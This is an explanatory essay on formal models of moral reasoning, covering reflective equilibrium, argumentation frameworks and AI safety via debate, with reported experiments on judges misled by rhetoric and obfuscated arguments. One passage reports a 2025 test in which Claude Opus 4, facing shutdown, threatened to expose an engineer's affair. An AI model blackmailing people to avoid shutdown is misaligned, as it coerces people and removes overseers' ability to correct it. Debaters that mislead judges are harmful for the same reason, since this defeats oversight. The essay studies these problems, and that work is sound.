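The computer first picks the theory that scores best with the current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats the two steps until nothing changes. The process always stops, because the score never falls and there are only finitely many combinations. It may stop before reaching the best combination, because each step changes only the theory or only the commitments. In 500 runs from random starting commitments, Beisbart and colleagues found that 95% ended at a combination with the highest possible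 score. With random weights instead, 88% did.

They call a combination an equilibrium if it has the highest possible score and its theory and commitments are consistent with each other. It is a full equilibrium if the theory also implies all the commitments and nothing else.

Beisbart and colleagues tried the model on seven sentences without any content. Ruth's case can supply sentences with the same logical pattern. Two are general: "Ruth ought to keep every promise of secrecy" and "Ruth ought always to do what has the best total result". The other five are about cases. She has promised silence in the first four, and warning Helen would have the better result.

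| Ruth ought to… | Keep every promise | Best total result |
|---|---|---|
| keep quiet about a surprise party | Yes | Yes |
| keep a dead friend's secret, whose effects nobody can foresee | Yes | No answer |
| keep quiet about Paul's plan to leave | Yes | No |
| report Paul's blackouts | No | Yes |
| give up her bus seat to a man on crutches | No answer | Yes |

Suppose Ruth starts out believing that she ought to bring about the best total result, but also that she ought to keep quiet in each of the first three cases. These beliefs conflict, because the first implies that she ought to warn Helen. The computer picks "keep every promise" as her theory, since it implies three of her four commitments. She then accepts this principle and what it implies about the cases, and has to decide what to do with her old belief about the best total result.

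If she denies it, her commitments match her theory exactly, so account is 1. But she has denied one starting commitment, so faithfulness is 1 − (1/7)² = 0.980. If she keeps it alongside the promise principle, faithfulness is 1 and account falls to 0.980. Systematicity is 1 either way, because she has only one principle in her theory. The result therefore depends on the weights:

| Weights (a, s, f) | Deny "best total result" | Keep it |
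|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | **0.998** | 0.993 |
| 0.10, 0.55, 0.35 | 0.993 | **0.998** |

With the weights in the first row, which Beisbart and colleagues use, Ruth resolves the contradiction. Swapping the weights for account and faithfulness gives her a higher score for keeping it. The highest-scoring combination is then inconsistent, so she has no equilibrium.

The model does not determine which weights are right. Beisbart and colleagues suggest that the method might include one fixed set, that the weights might vary with the topic, or that each person might choose her own. If each person chose her own, the method would fit almost any change of mind but give hardly any advice. They also think much of the old debate over reflective equilibrium was premature. In the model, the weights determine whether the method is too conservative, as critics said, and whether it removes contradictions,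 as defenders said.

### Coherent prejudice, starting points and rival equilibria

In Ruth's equilibrium under the first set of weights, she also accepts that she ought not to report Paul's blackouts, because "Keep every promise" implies it. She had no view about the blackouts to begin with, and the model has no penalty for acquiring one. Her opinions are now perfectly consistent, but the result is bad because Paul is still driving other people's children to school.

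Richard Brandt made the general objection in 1979 that the strength of someone's initial moral belief is no evidence that it is true, so fitting such beliefs together may only make a person's prejudices more consistent. A defender of this method would say that Ruth stopped too early, because anyone who thought about the blackouts for a minute would see that she should report them.

Suppose she also starts with this commitment. "Keep every promise" now requires her to deny two of her five starting commitments, the best-result principle and the duty to report Paul. "Best total result" requires her to give up two others, her silence about Paul's plan and about the dead friend. Under the first set of weights, both combinations score 0.992, and no other combination scores higher. Considering one more case has made a bad conclusion less secure, but Ruth now has two equilibria that give opposite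 answers about warning Helen.

Most people in her position would look for a better principle, such as keeping promises unless someone would suffer serious harm. Ruth can't adopt that principle in the model because the list of sentences is fixed from the start and doesn't include it. The model therefore leaves out the invention of new principles, which is often the hardest part of moral reasoning.

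Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium also expect background theories to expose prejudice. This works when the prejudice rests on a factual mistake, for example about the biology of race. It works less well when someone's basic values are terrible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that principles and theories affect the outcome only through the judgements of the person deliberating, so someone firmly committed to random killing might still endorse it at the end. It compares this person to a creationist who reaches unreasonable conclusions despite apparently following scientific procedure. The comparison is fair, although other scientists can show the creationist physical evidence, such as fossils, which has no clear equivalent in ethics.

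Starting points can also mislead people with decent values. In a 2015 study described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, professional philosophers judged moral cases differently depending on the cases' order and wording, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. The standard reply is that psychology is a background theory too, so people who know about order effects can correct for them. But Ruth can know that the order mattered without knowing which order gave the right answer. She could set aside the judgements that change when she considers the cases in reverse order, but she might not have many left.

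Different people also reach different equilibria. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modelled a community whose members were all guaranteed to reach an equilibrium of their own. Even with many constraints on deliberation, it was surprisingly hard to get the community to converge on a small number of equilibria.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon does not think this makes the method worthless. He recommends tracing where two people's reasoning diverged and asking whether one of them made a worse decision at that point. If neither did, perhaps both views are justified. That conclusion is reasonable for two philosophers but less useful to a company whose chatbot has to tell Ruth something, because the company must still pick one of the views and the method doesn't determine which.

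### A language model that corrects itself

Language models often fail to be consistent, let alone right. In *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, Betz and Richardson (2022) mention a model that placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris and Paris north of Warsaw. Delphi, the model trained on a crowd's moral judgements, labelled it wrong to hurt a cat so that a dog could survive, wrong to hurt the dog so that the cat could survive, and equally wrong to let both die.

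Betz and Richardson suspected that some of these contradictions arise because a model learns from many authors at once. Suppose three people rank Ann, Beth and Carla from tallest to shortest. One says Ann, Beth, Carla; another says Beth, Carla, Ann; and the third says Carla, Ann, Beth. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three think Ann is taller than Beth, two think Beth is taller than Carla, and two think Carla is taller than Ann. A model that follows the majority on each comparison will contradict itself. Social choice theorists call this a discursive dilemma.

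To test the idea, Betz and Richardson simulated 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author had a consistent ranking of some of 200 objects and wrote short texts about it in an artificial language. The language contained only the objects' names and two relations, which can be read as "taller" and "smaller". They then trained a separate T5 language model from scratch on each society's texts.

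They measured contradictions in sets of three sentences that cannot all be true. A model violates the rule if its two lowest degrees of belief in such a set add up to more than 1. For example, degrees of belief of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 violate it because 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2. Some models violated the rule in up to a fifth of the sets. Models tended to be more inconsistent when majority opinion in their society was more inconsistent, with a correlation of 0.54. This supports the explanation, though other things plainly mattered too.

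Betz and Richardson then had each model train on its own writing. At each of 600 steps, a program prompted the model with sentences it was confident about, and the model continued them, often by drawing out what they implied. The program kept the texts the model scored highest, hid the relation in each sentence, and trained the model to fill it in. In one group, with 15 authors who disagreed a lot, violations fell from roughly 15% to under 4%. Further training on the original authors' texts brought no comparable improvement, so more practice alone does not explain the gain. A follow-up, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (Betz and Richardson, 2023), found that similar self-training also made T5 models' degrees of belief obey the laws of probability more closely.

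The result is neat, but the task was quite different from moral reasoning. The simulated rankings were random, so there was no right answer about height for a model to approach, and the experiment could show only that its beliefs became more consistent. Betz and Richardson leave open whether large models trained on ordinary language could improve in the same way.

The experiment also lacks half of reflective equilibrium, the revision of principles. A model could change its judgement about whether Ann is taller than Beth, but it had no way to state, and so no way to reject, the rule that if Ann is taller than Beth and Beth is taller than Carla, then Ann is taller than Carla. Betz and Richardson acknowledge that they use a thin version of the method. It is too thin by the standard of the formal model that Betz helped to build a year earlier, under which previous attempts fall short because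 they don't test commitments against a separate theory.

### Written principles and one-way correction

Commercial models have explicit principles. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write a list of principles called a constitution. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against the principles and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers, then train it further using its own comparisons of answers.

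Brophy argues that the way language models are trained and tested already resembles wide reflective equilibrium. In this comparison, the raw training text, full of contradictory moral opinions, corresponds to people's unfiltered intuitions. Examples and preferences that people have selected correspond to considered judgements, and the model's resulting dispositions correspond to principles. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, corresponds to the search for counterexamples.

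The parallel is suggestive but loose. Brophy's table lists constitutions or drafts of them as considered judgements, principles and background theories, and an analogy is easier to find when the same thing can count as all three.

He is more persuasive in his criticism of current practice, where correction runs only from the principles to the answers. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example that needs no training. A model answers with the principles in view, evaluates and criticises its answer, and then revises it. Suppose one of the principles is to respect confidences, and the model first advises Ruth to report the blackouts. It might identify the conflict and change its advice to silence. In reflective equilibrium, someone would also have to ask whether the principle needs an exception.

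Brophy wants developers to build this mutual correction into their process. They would collect draft principles from experts and the public, try them on cases with a varied group of people, and check the principles and the judgements about cases against ethical theories, law and psychology. If the model's answers kept conflicting with the constitution, the constitution would be reviewed under human oversight. He thinks this would also give the principles more legitimacy, since they now mostly reflect developers' choices. He offers no experiment to show that the resulting models would behave better. A developer who revises the principles between models because of cases that went wrong is already slowly correcting in both directions.

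Brophy accepts that the designers do the reflecting. What he calls the model's judgements are outputs rather than beliefs, and developers may care more about safe behaviour, or about avoiding scandal, than about whether their principles are justified. This limits what an equilibrium could achieve. One of his main examples is a test from May 2025 in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, facing shutdown, threatened to expose a fictional engineer's affair. He takes this as a sign that principles and judgements were out of balance. But the principle that blackmail is wrong needed no revision. The model failed to act on it, and better-justified principles would not have fixed that.

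## How can a moral disagreement be written down as a formal argument?

Scanlon advised people who reach different equilibria to trace where their reasoning diverged. That is easier with a shared diagram of the dispute. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a simple diagram that shows only which arguments attack which others.

Dung's *argumentation framework* is a pair:

AF = ⟨AR, attacks⟩

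AR is a set of arguments, and attacks(x, y) means that x is an objection to y. On paper, the arguments are dots and the attacks are arrows between them. The aim is to find sets of arguments that a reasonable person could accept together. Bench-Capon (2003), in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, sets out Dung's definitions:

- A set is *conflict-free* if none of its members attacks another.
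- An argument x is *acceptable* with respect to a set S if, for every y that attacks x, some member of S attacks y.
- A conflict-free set is *admissible* if all its members are acceptable with respect to it, so that it can answer every objection.
- A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that does not fit inside any larger admissible set.

When the arrows form no loops, there is exactly one preferred extension, and anyone can find it by hand. We accept every argument that nothing attacks, delete every argument that an accepted one attacks, and repeat. For example, suppose someone argues that Ruth should report Paul's blackouts, Paul objects that she promised to keep quiet, and Helen replies that no promise covers a danger to children. Nothing attacks Helen's reply, so we accept it and delete Paul's objection. Nothing then attacks the argument for reporting Paul, so we accept that too.

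The case of the lease does contain a loop. "Keep quiet, because you promised" and "warn Helen, because the lease could ruin her" attack each other, so there are two preferred extensions, each containing one argument. Both positions are defensible, and Dung's framework gives Ruth no reason to prefer either.

### Adding values

Bench-Capon thinks a tie between arguments is acceptable for questions of fact, where an observation can break it. But people often disagree about what to do even when they agree on the facts. For example, one person wants higher taxes to promote equality, and another wants lower taxes to promote enterprise. Each may accept that the other's policy would work and that its aim is good, but they disagree about which aim matters more.

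His *value-based argumentation framework* has three further parts:

VAF = ⟨AR, attacks, V, val, P⟩

V is a set of values, val(x) is the value that argument x promotes, and P is the set of possible audiences. An *audience* is a ranking of the values, whether or not any real person holds it. Write v >ₐ w if audience a ranks v above w. An attack that succeeds is called a defeat:

x defeats y for audience a if and only if attacks(x, y) and not val(y) >ₐ val(x)

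An attack therefore fails only when the audience ranks the value of the attacked argument higher than that of the attacking argument, so it succeeds if both promote the same value. *Value-based Argumentation* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2021) gives the example of Sarah, who cannot afford a holiday if she buys a new car. If she prefers the holiday, she can ignore this objection to it and keep driving her old car.

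Deleting the attacks that fail for an audience leaves an ordinary framework, which determines the arguments that audience accepts. If no loop consists entirely of arguments with the same value, every audience that ranks all the values has exactly one preferred extension. This is because every loop then contains an attack from an argument with a lower-ranked value on one with a higher-ranked value, and that attack fails, which breaks the loop. In Ruth's case, the argument for silence promotes loyalty and the argument for the warning promotes protection from harm, so an audience accepts only the argument whose value it ranks higher.

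### Hal, Carla and the insulin

The standard example comes from the legal theorists Jules Coleman and George Christie. Hal, who is diabetic, has lost his insulin in an accident that wasn't his fault, and he will soon fall into a coma. He hurries to the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. She is out, so he goes in and uses some of her insulin. Was he justified, and does he owe her compensation?

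| Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A. Hal is justified, because people may use others' property to save their own lives | Life | None |
| B. It is wrong to infringe someone's property rights | Property | A |
| C. If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights | Property | B |
| D. Hal could take the insulin even if he were too poor to pay, because nobody should die of poverty, so he need not pay | Life | C |

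Coleman's version has only the first three arguments. Because B and C both promote property, C defeats B for every audience, which leaves A undefeated. Everyone should therefore accept that Hal may take the insulin and that he must pay for it.

Christie added D because he did not want to insist on payment. If the values are ignored, D removes C, so C no longer removes B, and B removes A. The result is absurd, because adding an argument on behalf of the poor makes it wrong for Hal to save his life.

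With the values, the result depends on the audience:

| | Life above property | Property above life |
|---|---|---|
| D's attack on C | Succeeds | Fails |
| C's attack on B | Succeeds, but D has removed C | Succeeds |
| B's attack on A | Fails | Succeeds, but C has removed B |
| Accepted set | A, B, D | A, C, D |

Both audiences accept A, so they agree that Hal was justified. Bench-Capon calls an argument that every audience accepts *objectively acceptable*. C is only *subjectively acceptable*, meaning that some audience accepts it. The audiences now disagree only about whether Hal has to pay, because they rank the values differently.

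The accepted sets are a little strange, however, because the first audience accepts both that Hal was justified and that he wronged Carla, although the second claim is an objection to the first. An audience can accept an objection and still think it carries too little weight. This resembles the view that a person can do the right thing in a hard case and still have something to regret. The second audience likewise accepts D, the point about poverty, but considers it too weak to cancel the debt.

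A new argument can undo the agreement about A. Suppose someone objects that Hal is endangering Carla's life (F). F promotes life, as A does, so its attack on A succeeds for both audiences. The only reply so far is C, on the grounds that compensation would protect Carla. That reply defeats F only for the audience that puts property first, so the audience that puts life first now rejects A, the argument that Hal may save his life.

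The story usually avoids this by adding that Hal checks that Carla has plenty of insulin (G). G is a fact, and Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every audience must rank highest, because preferring life to the facts would be wishful thinking. G defeats F, so both audiences accept A again. If nobody knows how much insulin Carla has, G and its denial attack each other, and each audience has two preferred extensions. To persuade a determined opponent, an argument must then be accepted under every ranking of the values and every way of settling the uncertain facts.

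### Finding the arguments

Someone still has to think of the arguments. Atkinson and Bench-Capon use a template for arguments about what to do. Applied to Ruth, it has five slots:

- *Circumstances:* Helen is about to sign a lease and does not know that Paul plans to leave.
- *Action:* Ruth warns her.
- *New circumstances:* Helen knows about the plan.
- *Goal:* Helen does not sign.
- *Value:* Helen's financial security.

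The template comes with seventeen critical questions, and any answer that counts against the argument becomes an attack on it. Some questions are about facts, such as whether Paul has really decided to leave, or whether Helen would believe Ruth and then refuse to sign. Others are about alternatives, such as pressing Paul to tell Helen himself, or about side effects on other values, such as the broken promise. One is whether the value is legitimate. The last is whether other people could change the plan's outcome by how they act, as Paul would if he denied everything.

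The template has an advantage over the programs that compared cases because it supplies a list of "what if" questions. The ethicists who graded Truth-Teller wanted that program to generate such questions. The template also prompts Ruth to look for missing facts before she takes a side.

A program can generate the arguments if someone first lists the possible situations, the actions that lead from one to another, and the values that each step promotes or demotes. Atkinson and Bench-Capon do this for a British debate about road deaths. The government can install speed cameras, which intrude on privacy, or educate drivers, which costs money. The example assumes that drivers would slow down in response and that fewer people would then die. If the government ranks its budget first, life second and privacy third, it should install the cameras. If it ranks its budget first, privacy second and life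 third, it should do nothing, because it has no affordable way to save lives without intruding on privacy. If it ranks life first, either policy is defensible, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon lean towards education because it doesn't intrude on privacy.

The assumptions about drivers matter too. With the first ranking, the government should install cameras even if everyone keeps speeding, but the reason changes from saving lives to helping the budget. Debaters who recorded only the conclusion would miss this change.

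### An adviser for several stakeholders

In these examples, one audience at a time evaluates the arguments, but a machine that serves several people may have to satisfy all of them at once. Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) propose an adviser called Jiminy, which represents each stakeholder by a set of norms and the arguments that follow from them.

Suppose the bakery uses a software assistant that handles both partners' messages, and the assistant comes across Paul's plan to leave. Paul's norms require it to keep his messages private, but Helen's require it to tell her about risks to the business. Jiminy would first put the stakeholders' arguments together and check whether they already resolve the dilemma, which they do not in this case.

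Jiminy would next combine the norms, because together they may support a conclusion that no single stakeholder could reach. For example, the software company may have a norm that the assistant should remind users to confirm staffing before any large commitment. Together with Helen's information about the lease, this norm supports telling her to ask Paul, before she signs, whether he will manage the second shop. Helen then has a chance to learn his plans without the assistant revealing anything from his messages.

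If combining the norms also fails, Jiminy applies rules about whose norms take precedence in a given context. One such rule might put Helen's norms first when her savings are at stake. In terms of the diagram, Liao and colleagues describe the three methods as adding arguments, adding attacks and revising attacks.

The order is sensible because the parties try to agree before anyone is overruled. It also postpones the hardest question, because someone has to write the rules for the last step. A rule that puts Helen first whenever money is involved would settle the bakery dispute in her favour before Paul had offered any argument.

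### Sergot's objection

According to *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020), the logician Marek Sergot said at a 2016 seminar that this way of representing the insulin case "does not work well and does not scale".

Finding which arguments a given audience accepts is quick, but deciding whether an argument is acceptable to some audience, or to all of them, may be slow. Ten values have 3,628,800 possible rankings, and according to Atkinson and Bench-Capon, no known method for deciding this is always fast. However, Bench-Capon points out that many disputes involve only two values.

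The work of writing the diagram is a more serious problem. Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe a framework for seven court cases about property, mostly in wild animals, with about two dozen arguments and therefore more than 500 ordered pairs in which one argument might attack the other. A single arrow can change a lot, as the story of Hal and F shows, and each new argument has to be compared with all the old ones.

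Sergot's alternative uses *defeasible conditional imperatives*, which are instructions that apply under stated conditions and give way to exceptions or to stronger instructions. He wrote them in answer set programming, a language in which a programmer states rules and a solver finds the sets of conclusions that satisfy them. A rule for the insulin case might look like this:

compensate ← took insulin, not too poor

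Under one rule, Hal must compensate Carla if he took her insulin and nothing shows that he is too poor to pay. The programmer could add the rule "do not take other people's property" and rank "take what you need to stay alive" above it. The same rules apply if Hal turns out to be rich, or if he takes a coat in a snowstorm instead of insulin, so nobody has to draw a new diagram.

A list of rules probably scales better. But the programmer has to decide which rule has priority, which amounts to ranking life and property. A list also makes it harder to see what two opponents agree about, and showing that agreement is the main attraction of Bench-Capon's diagram.

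### Who ranks the values and writes the arguments?

Once people agree on the arguments, the attacks between them and a ranking of values, the set of accepted arguments follows, and anyone can check it. The formalism does not determine which ranking is right. An audience that ranks loyalty to friends above children's safety will conclude, without any mathematical error, that Ruth should say nothing about the blackouts.

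Agreement among audiences is also weaker evidence than the term "objectively acceptable" suggests. It means that an argument is acceptable under every ranking of the values, given the current list of arguments. D passes this test in the insulin case only because nothing attacks it. Bench-Capon assumes that the disputants already agree on which arguments to consider and which ones attack which others, but real opponents often disagree about this.

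The agreement also does not extend to people who cannot rank the values. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (2011) allows an audience to leave some values unranked, and attacks between arguments with those values succeed. Someone who cannot decide between life and property therefore accepts only B and D, and rejects Hal's justification, though she would accept it if she ranked the two values either way. It would be odd to tell her that her uncertainty makes Hal's action wrong.

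A group can have trouble forming an audience. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019), which uses a debate about banning diesel cars, defines an audience as a linear ordering of values, with no ties or loops. If three people vote on each pair of values, the majority's ranking may form a loop, as it did with the heights of Ann, Beth and Carla.

Even the choice of values can reverse a verdict. *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS* (Badea, 2022) models Hal's choice without arguments. It scores each action +1, 0 or −1 on each value, and counts Hal's life and Carla's life as separate values. A selfish Hal, who ranks his own life first, takes the insulin. An egalitarian Hal puts both lives on the top level and property below them. Taking the insulin scores +1 for his life and −1 for Carla's, and leaving it scores the reverse, so both actions total 0 on that level.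 Property then breaks the tie in favour of leaving the insulin, and Hal presumably dies.

This result depends on what is recorded about Carla's insulin supply. If she has plenty, taking some scores 0 for her life instead of −1, and leaving it also scores 0. The top-level totals become +1 for taking the insulin and −1 for leaving it, so the egalitarian Hal now takes it, even though his ranking has not changed.

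A language model could do much of this writing, which would greatly reduce the labour that worried Sergot. It can read Ruth's story and list arguments, values and attacks in seconds, and a separate program can then compute exactly what each audience accepts. People could inspect the diagram, strike out a bad argument and see whether the verdict changes, which nobody could do with Delphi. But people might check the arguments in front of them and overlook one that the model left out. If the model never mentions that Carla may need the insulin herself, the diagram will look complete and every audience will agree that Hal was justified. An opponent in a judged debate would at least have a reason to raise that possibility.

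## Does a debate before a judge lead to better moral verdicts?

In a judged debate, each side gains by pointing out what the other omits. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) based a training method on this incentive in *AI safety via debate*. They were mainly concerned with how people could supervise AI systems that know far more than their supervisors. They hoped that someone who could not answer a question unaided could still tell which of two experts had the better case.

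### How the game works

The simplest version has two AI debaters and a human judge:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and training makes each of them better at winning.

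The game is a way to guide a system. After training, developers can stop at step 2 and use the answer. They can also save the judge's time by training another model to predict the judge's decisions.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a person choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins. Nobody has mentioned air fares, but if the fare were a better objection to Bali, a strong debater would have raised it instead. One short exchange between strong debaters is therefore evidence about all the arguments they left out. Similarly, a single game of Go is evidence about which professional is stronger, even for a spectator who can only count the score.

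The case for debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater does best by telling the truth, because the opponent will expose any lie. Two rules should help. First, debaters choose their own sides, so neither has to defend a falsehood, and either may argue that the question is too hard to answer. Second, a debater loses if even one of their claims is refuted. This keeps debates short, because the opponent can go straight to the weakest claim.

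### What the mathematics shows

Irving and colleagues support their hope with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They replace the judge with a fast program, H, which outputs 1 if it accepts an answer and 0 if it doesn't. On its own, H can settle only easy questions. If one expert supplies a solution, H can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as a large sudoku. With two opposed experts, it can go much further. Alice has a winning strategy on question q if

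∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂ … H(q, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …) = 1

In words, Alice can make an opening statement x₁ such that, for every reply y₁ from Bob, she can make a further statement x₂, and so on until H accepts her answer. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

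Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are really 25. Bob makes her split the count, and she says that there are 15 up to 50 and 11 above it. The first figure is right, so Bob challenges the second, and Alice has to split that one too. After at most seven splits, she is defending a false claim about a single number, perhaps that 99 is prime, and the judge only has to divide 99 by 3. For a count up to a billion, about 30 splits are enough, so the judge checks about 30 additions and one number instead of counting the primes.

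The result assumes that the judge, though limited, never makes a mistake, and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues acknowledge this and call the argument an analogy. A real debater might also win by confusing its opponent. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites later work by Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues on when debate still works despite *obfuscated arguments*. These arguments are so tangled that an honest opponent may know something is wrong but be unable to find the false step.

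A more basic difficulty is that it is unclear how Alice should split a moral claim, such as that Ruth's loyalty to Paul outweighs Helen's savings, or what the judge could check at the end as easily as dividing a number by 3. In the counting debate, her error is in a specific place, and Bob can find it by following the splits.

### Moral questions and biased judges

Irving and colleagues informally tested debate with a game in which two people saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about it before a judge who could not see it. Each debater could reveal one pixel. The honest debater usually won, but Irving and colleagues conceded that someone could trust debate to tell cats from dogs and still doubt it for complex moral questions. They were unsure whether argument could move people away from moral feelings that were wrong to begin with.

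One reason for doubt is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds right. The game is short, which may make this worse. If both debaters accept a premise, neither has a reason to defend it, but the judge may reject it. In a debate about Paul's blackouts, both debaters might assume that another blackout is likely, while the judge assumes that the first was a fluke.

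Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, described debate as an amplifier of the judge's strengths and faults. A good judge can follow arguments she would never have thought of, and can drop a prejudice once a debater points it out. But a judge who enjoys hearing his prejudices confirmed will reward debaters for confirming them, so training will make the debaters more prejudiced than he is. Irving and Askell suspected that debate works only when the judge's ability is above some threshold, and they did not know whether most people are above it.

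In one informal trial of debate, an honest expert and a lying one argued about theoretical computer science before a layperson, who picked the liar as the honest one. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert had no way of knowing this. In the next trial, the judge could ask questions throughout, and every judge who saw the transcript picked the honest expert.

In that trial, at least, everyone could later identify the honest side. For questions of value, Irving and Askell define the right answer as the one a person would give if she had unlimited knowledge and time and no biases. This is reflective equilibrium again, and they admit that real people may not have one. They also expect people to keep disagreeing however long they reflect. In such cases, they want the system to choose an action that is reasonable on either view, or to wait. Waiting is often wise, but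 it isn't neutral in Ruth's case, because if she does nothing, she keeps the promise and Helen signs the lease.

### Experiments with known answers

Most experiments on debate in ordinary language compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The researchers make the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in a position similar to the judge's.

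In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo defended different answers over three rounds, using at most 900 words in total. A program marked which of their quotations appeared in the story.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
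|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by having them write several arguments at each turn and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. The model judge became more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. As Irving and colleagues had hoped, skill helped the side with the truth more than it helped the liar.

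In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater and equal or weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, an adviser who is wrong half the time is easy to beat. Debate also beat a judge answering alone, which is a harder comparison, when the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. When everyone had the same information, debate brought little or no benefit, even to judges weaker than the debaters.

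Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how a real chatbot works. When the adviser argued alone, the judge found it equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at spotting wrong answers, but slightly worse at accepting right ones.

These models are out of date, but the difference between the tasks still matters for ethics. In Khan's experiment, the debaters could tell the judge what the story said. A judge in Ruth's case usually knows all the facts already, so the case resembles the tasks on which debate helped least. It resembles them less if the debaters can find a new fact, such as a clause in the lease.

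### Contested claims and skilful rhetoric

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people with strong opinions judged claims about COVID-19, a task closer to moral disagreement than answering questions about science-fiction stories. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. Each judge answered true or false, went through three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o consultant, and then answered again.

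Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 60.0%. Judges with mainstream views were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Among sceptics the difference was 4.7 points, which could easily be chance. Much of debate's advantage over consultancy came from judges who started with the correct answer, about half of whom gave it up when a lone consultant argued against it.

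Debate did less well at correcting confident mistakes. Among judges who were wrong and at least 70% confident, a third switched to the right answer after a debate, compared with 42% after a consultancy. The groups were too small to show that consultancy is better at this. But correcting confident mistakes is what matters most in a moral debate, and the experiment gives little reason to think that having an opponent helps. The judges were also deciding factual questions, whose answers experts had checked against scientific papers. They did not have to make moral judgments, such as whether a lockdown was worth the schooling that children lost.

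In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetoric could mislead a judge even when the opponent could reply. Each of their 369 judges read one debate about a detective story, in which one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a trick, such as repeating an early impression, reasoning fallaciously, adding professional jargon or arguing at greater length.

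The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. No single trick had a statistically significant effect, so it is unclear which of them caused the shift. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one of six language models and turned none of them against the side using it. The tricks they tested were therefore stronger than average, but training a debater to win would also select for effective tricks.

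Judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the truth spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second, so the first speaker won about six debates in ten regardless of the truth. There were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the stories themselves may explain part of the first speaker's advantage. A developer can deal with speaking order by running each debate in both orders, but rhetoric is harder to deal with, since only 30% of the judges correctly identified which side had used a trick.

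More encouragingly, judges who cited physical evidence to explain their decision were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. They may just have been better judges, but the result is a reason to ask which parts of a moral debate offer comparable evidence for a judge to examine.

### Ruth's case before a judge

Suppose one debater argues that Ruth should warn Helen, and another argues that Ruth should keep quiet. The judge knows the story and may ask to see documents.

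| Point in the debate | What the judge can check |
|---|---|
| The case for the warning starts from the claim that the lease ties Helen down for five years. | A fact. The lease lets her leave after one year for a fee. |
| The case for silence starts from the principle that Ruth must keep every promise. | Consistency. The same debater agrees that Ruth should report Paul's blackouts, so the principle needs an exception. |
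| The opponent of the warning points out that Helen might dismiss Paul before he has another job. | An omitted party. The case for the warning had ignored what happens to Paul. |
| The supporter of the warning replies that the bakery's staff could lose their jobs too. | Another omitted party, and a fact about the bakery's finances. |
| The supporter of the warning suggests giving Paul a day to tell Helen himself. | A fact. Helen signs this afternoon, so there is no time. |
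| One debater holds that sparing Helen a costly year matters more than Paul's trust and his job. The other holds the reverse. | Nothing further. Only the weight of the values is left. |

The first five points improve the judge's understanding a good deal. The judge at first had to weigh Helen's ruin against an absolute promise, and now has to weigh one bad year for the bakery against a betrayed confidence and a possible dismissal. An opponent had a reason to look for each correction, whereas a single adviser who favoured the warning might never have mentioned the clause about leaving early.

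But the game's rules fit this debate badly. The debater who argued for warning Helen made a false claim about the lease, and one refuted claim is enough to lose. That rule suits a mathematical proof, which fails if any step fails, but a moral argument can still hold when one of its reasons is refuted. A costly year may be reason enough to warn Helen, even without the claim about the lease.

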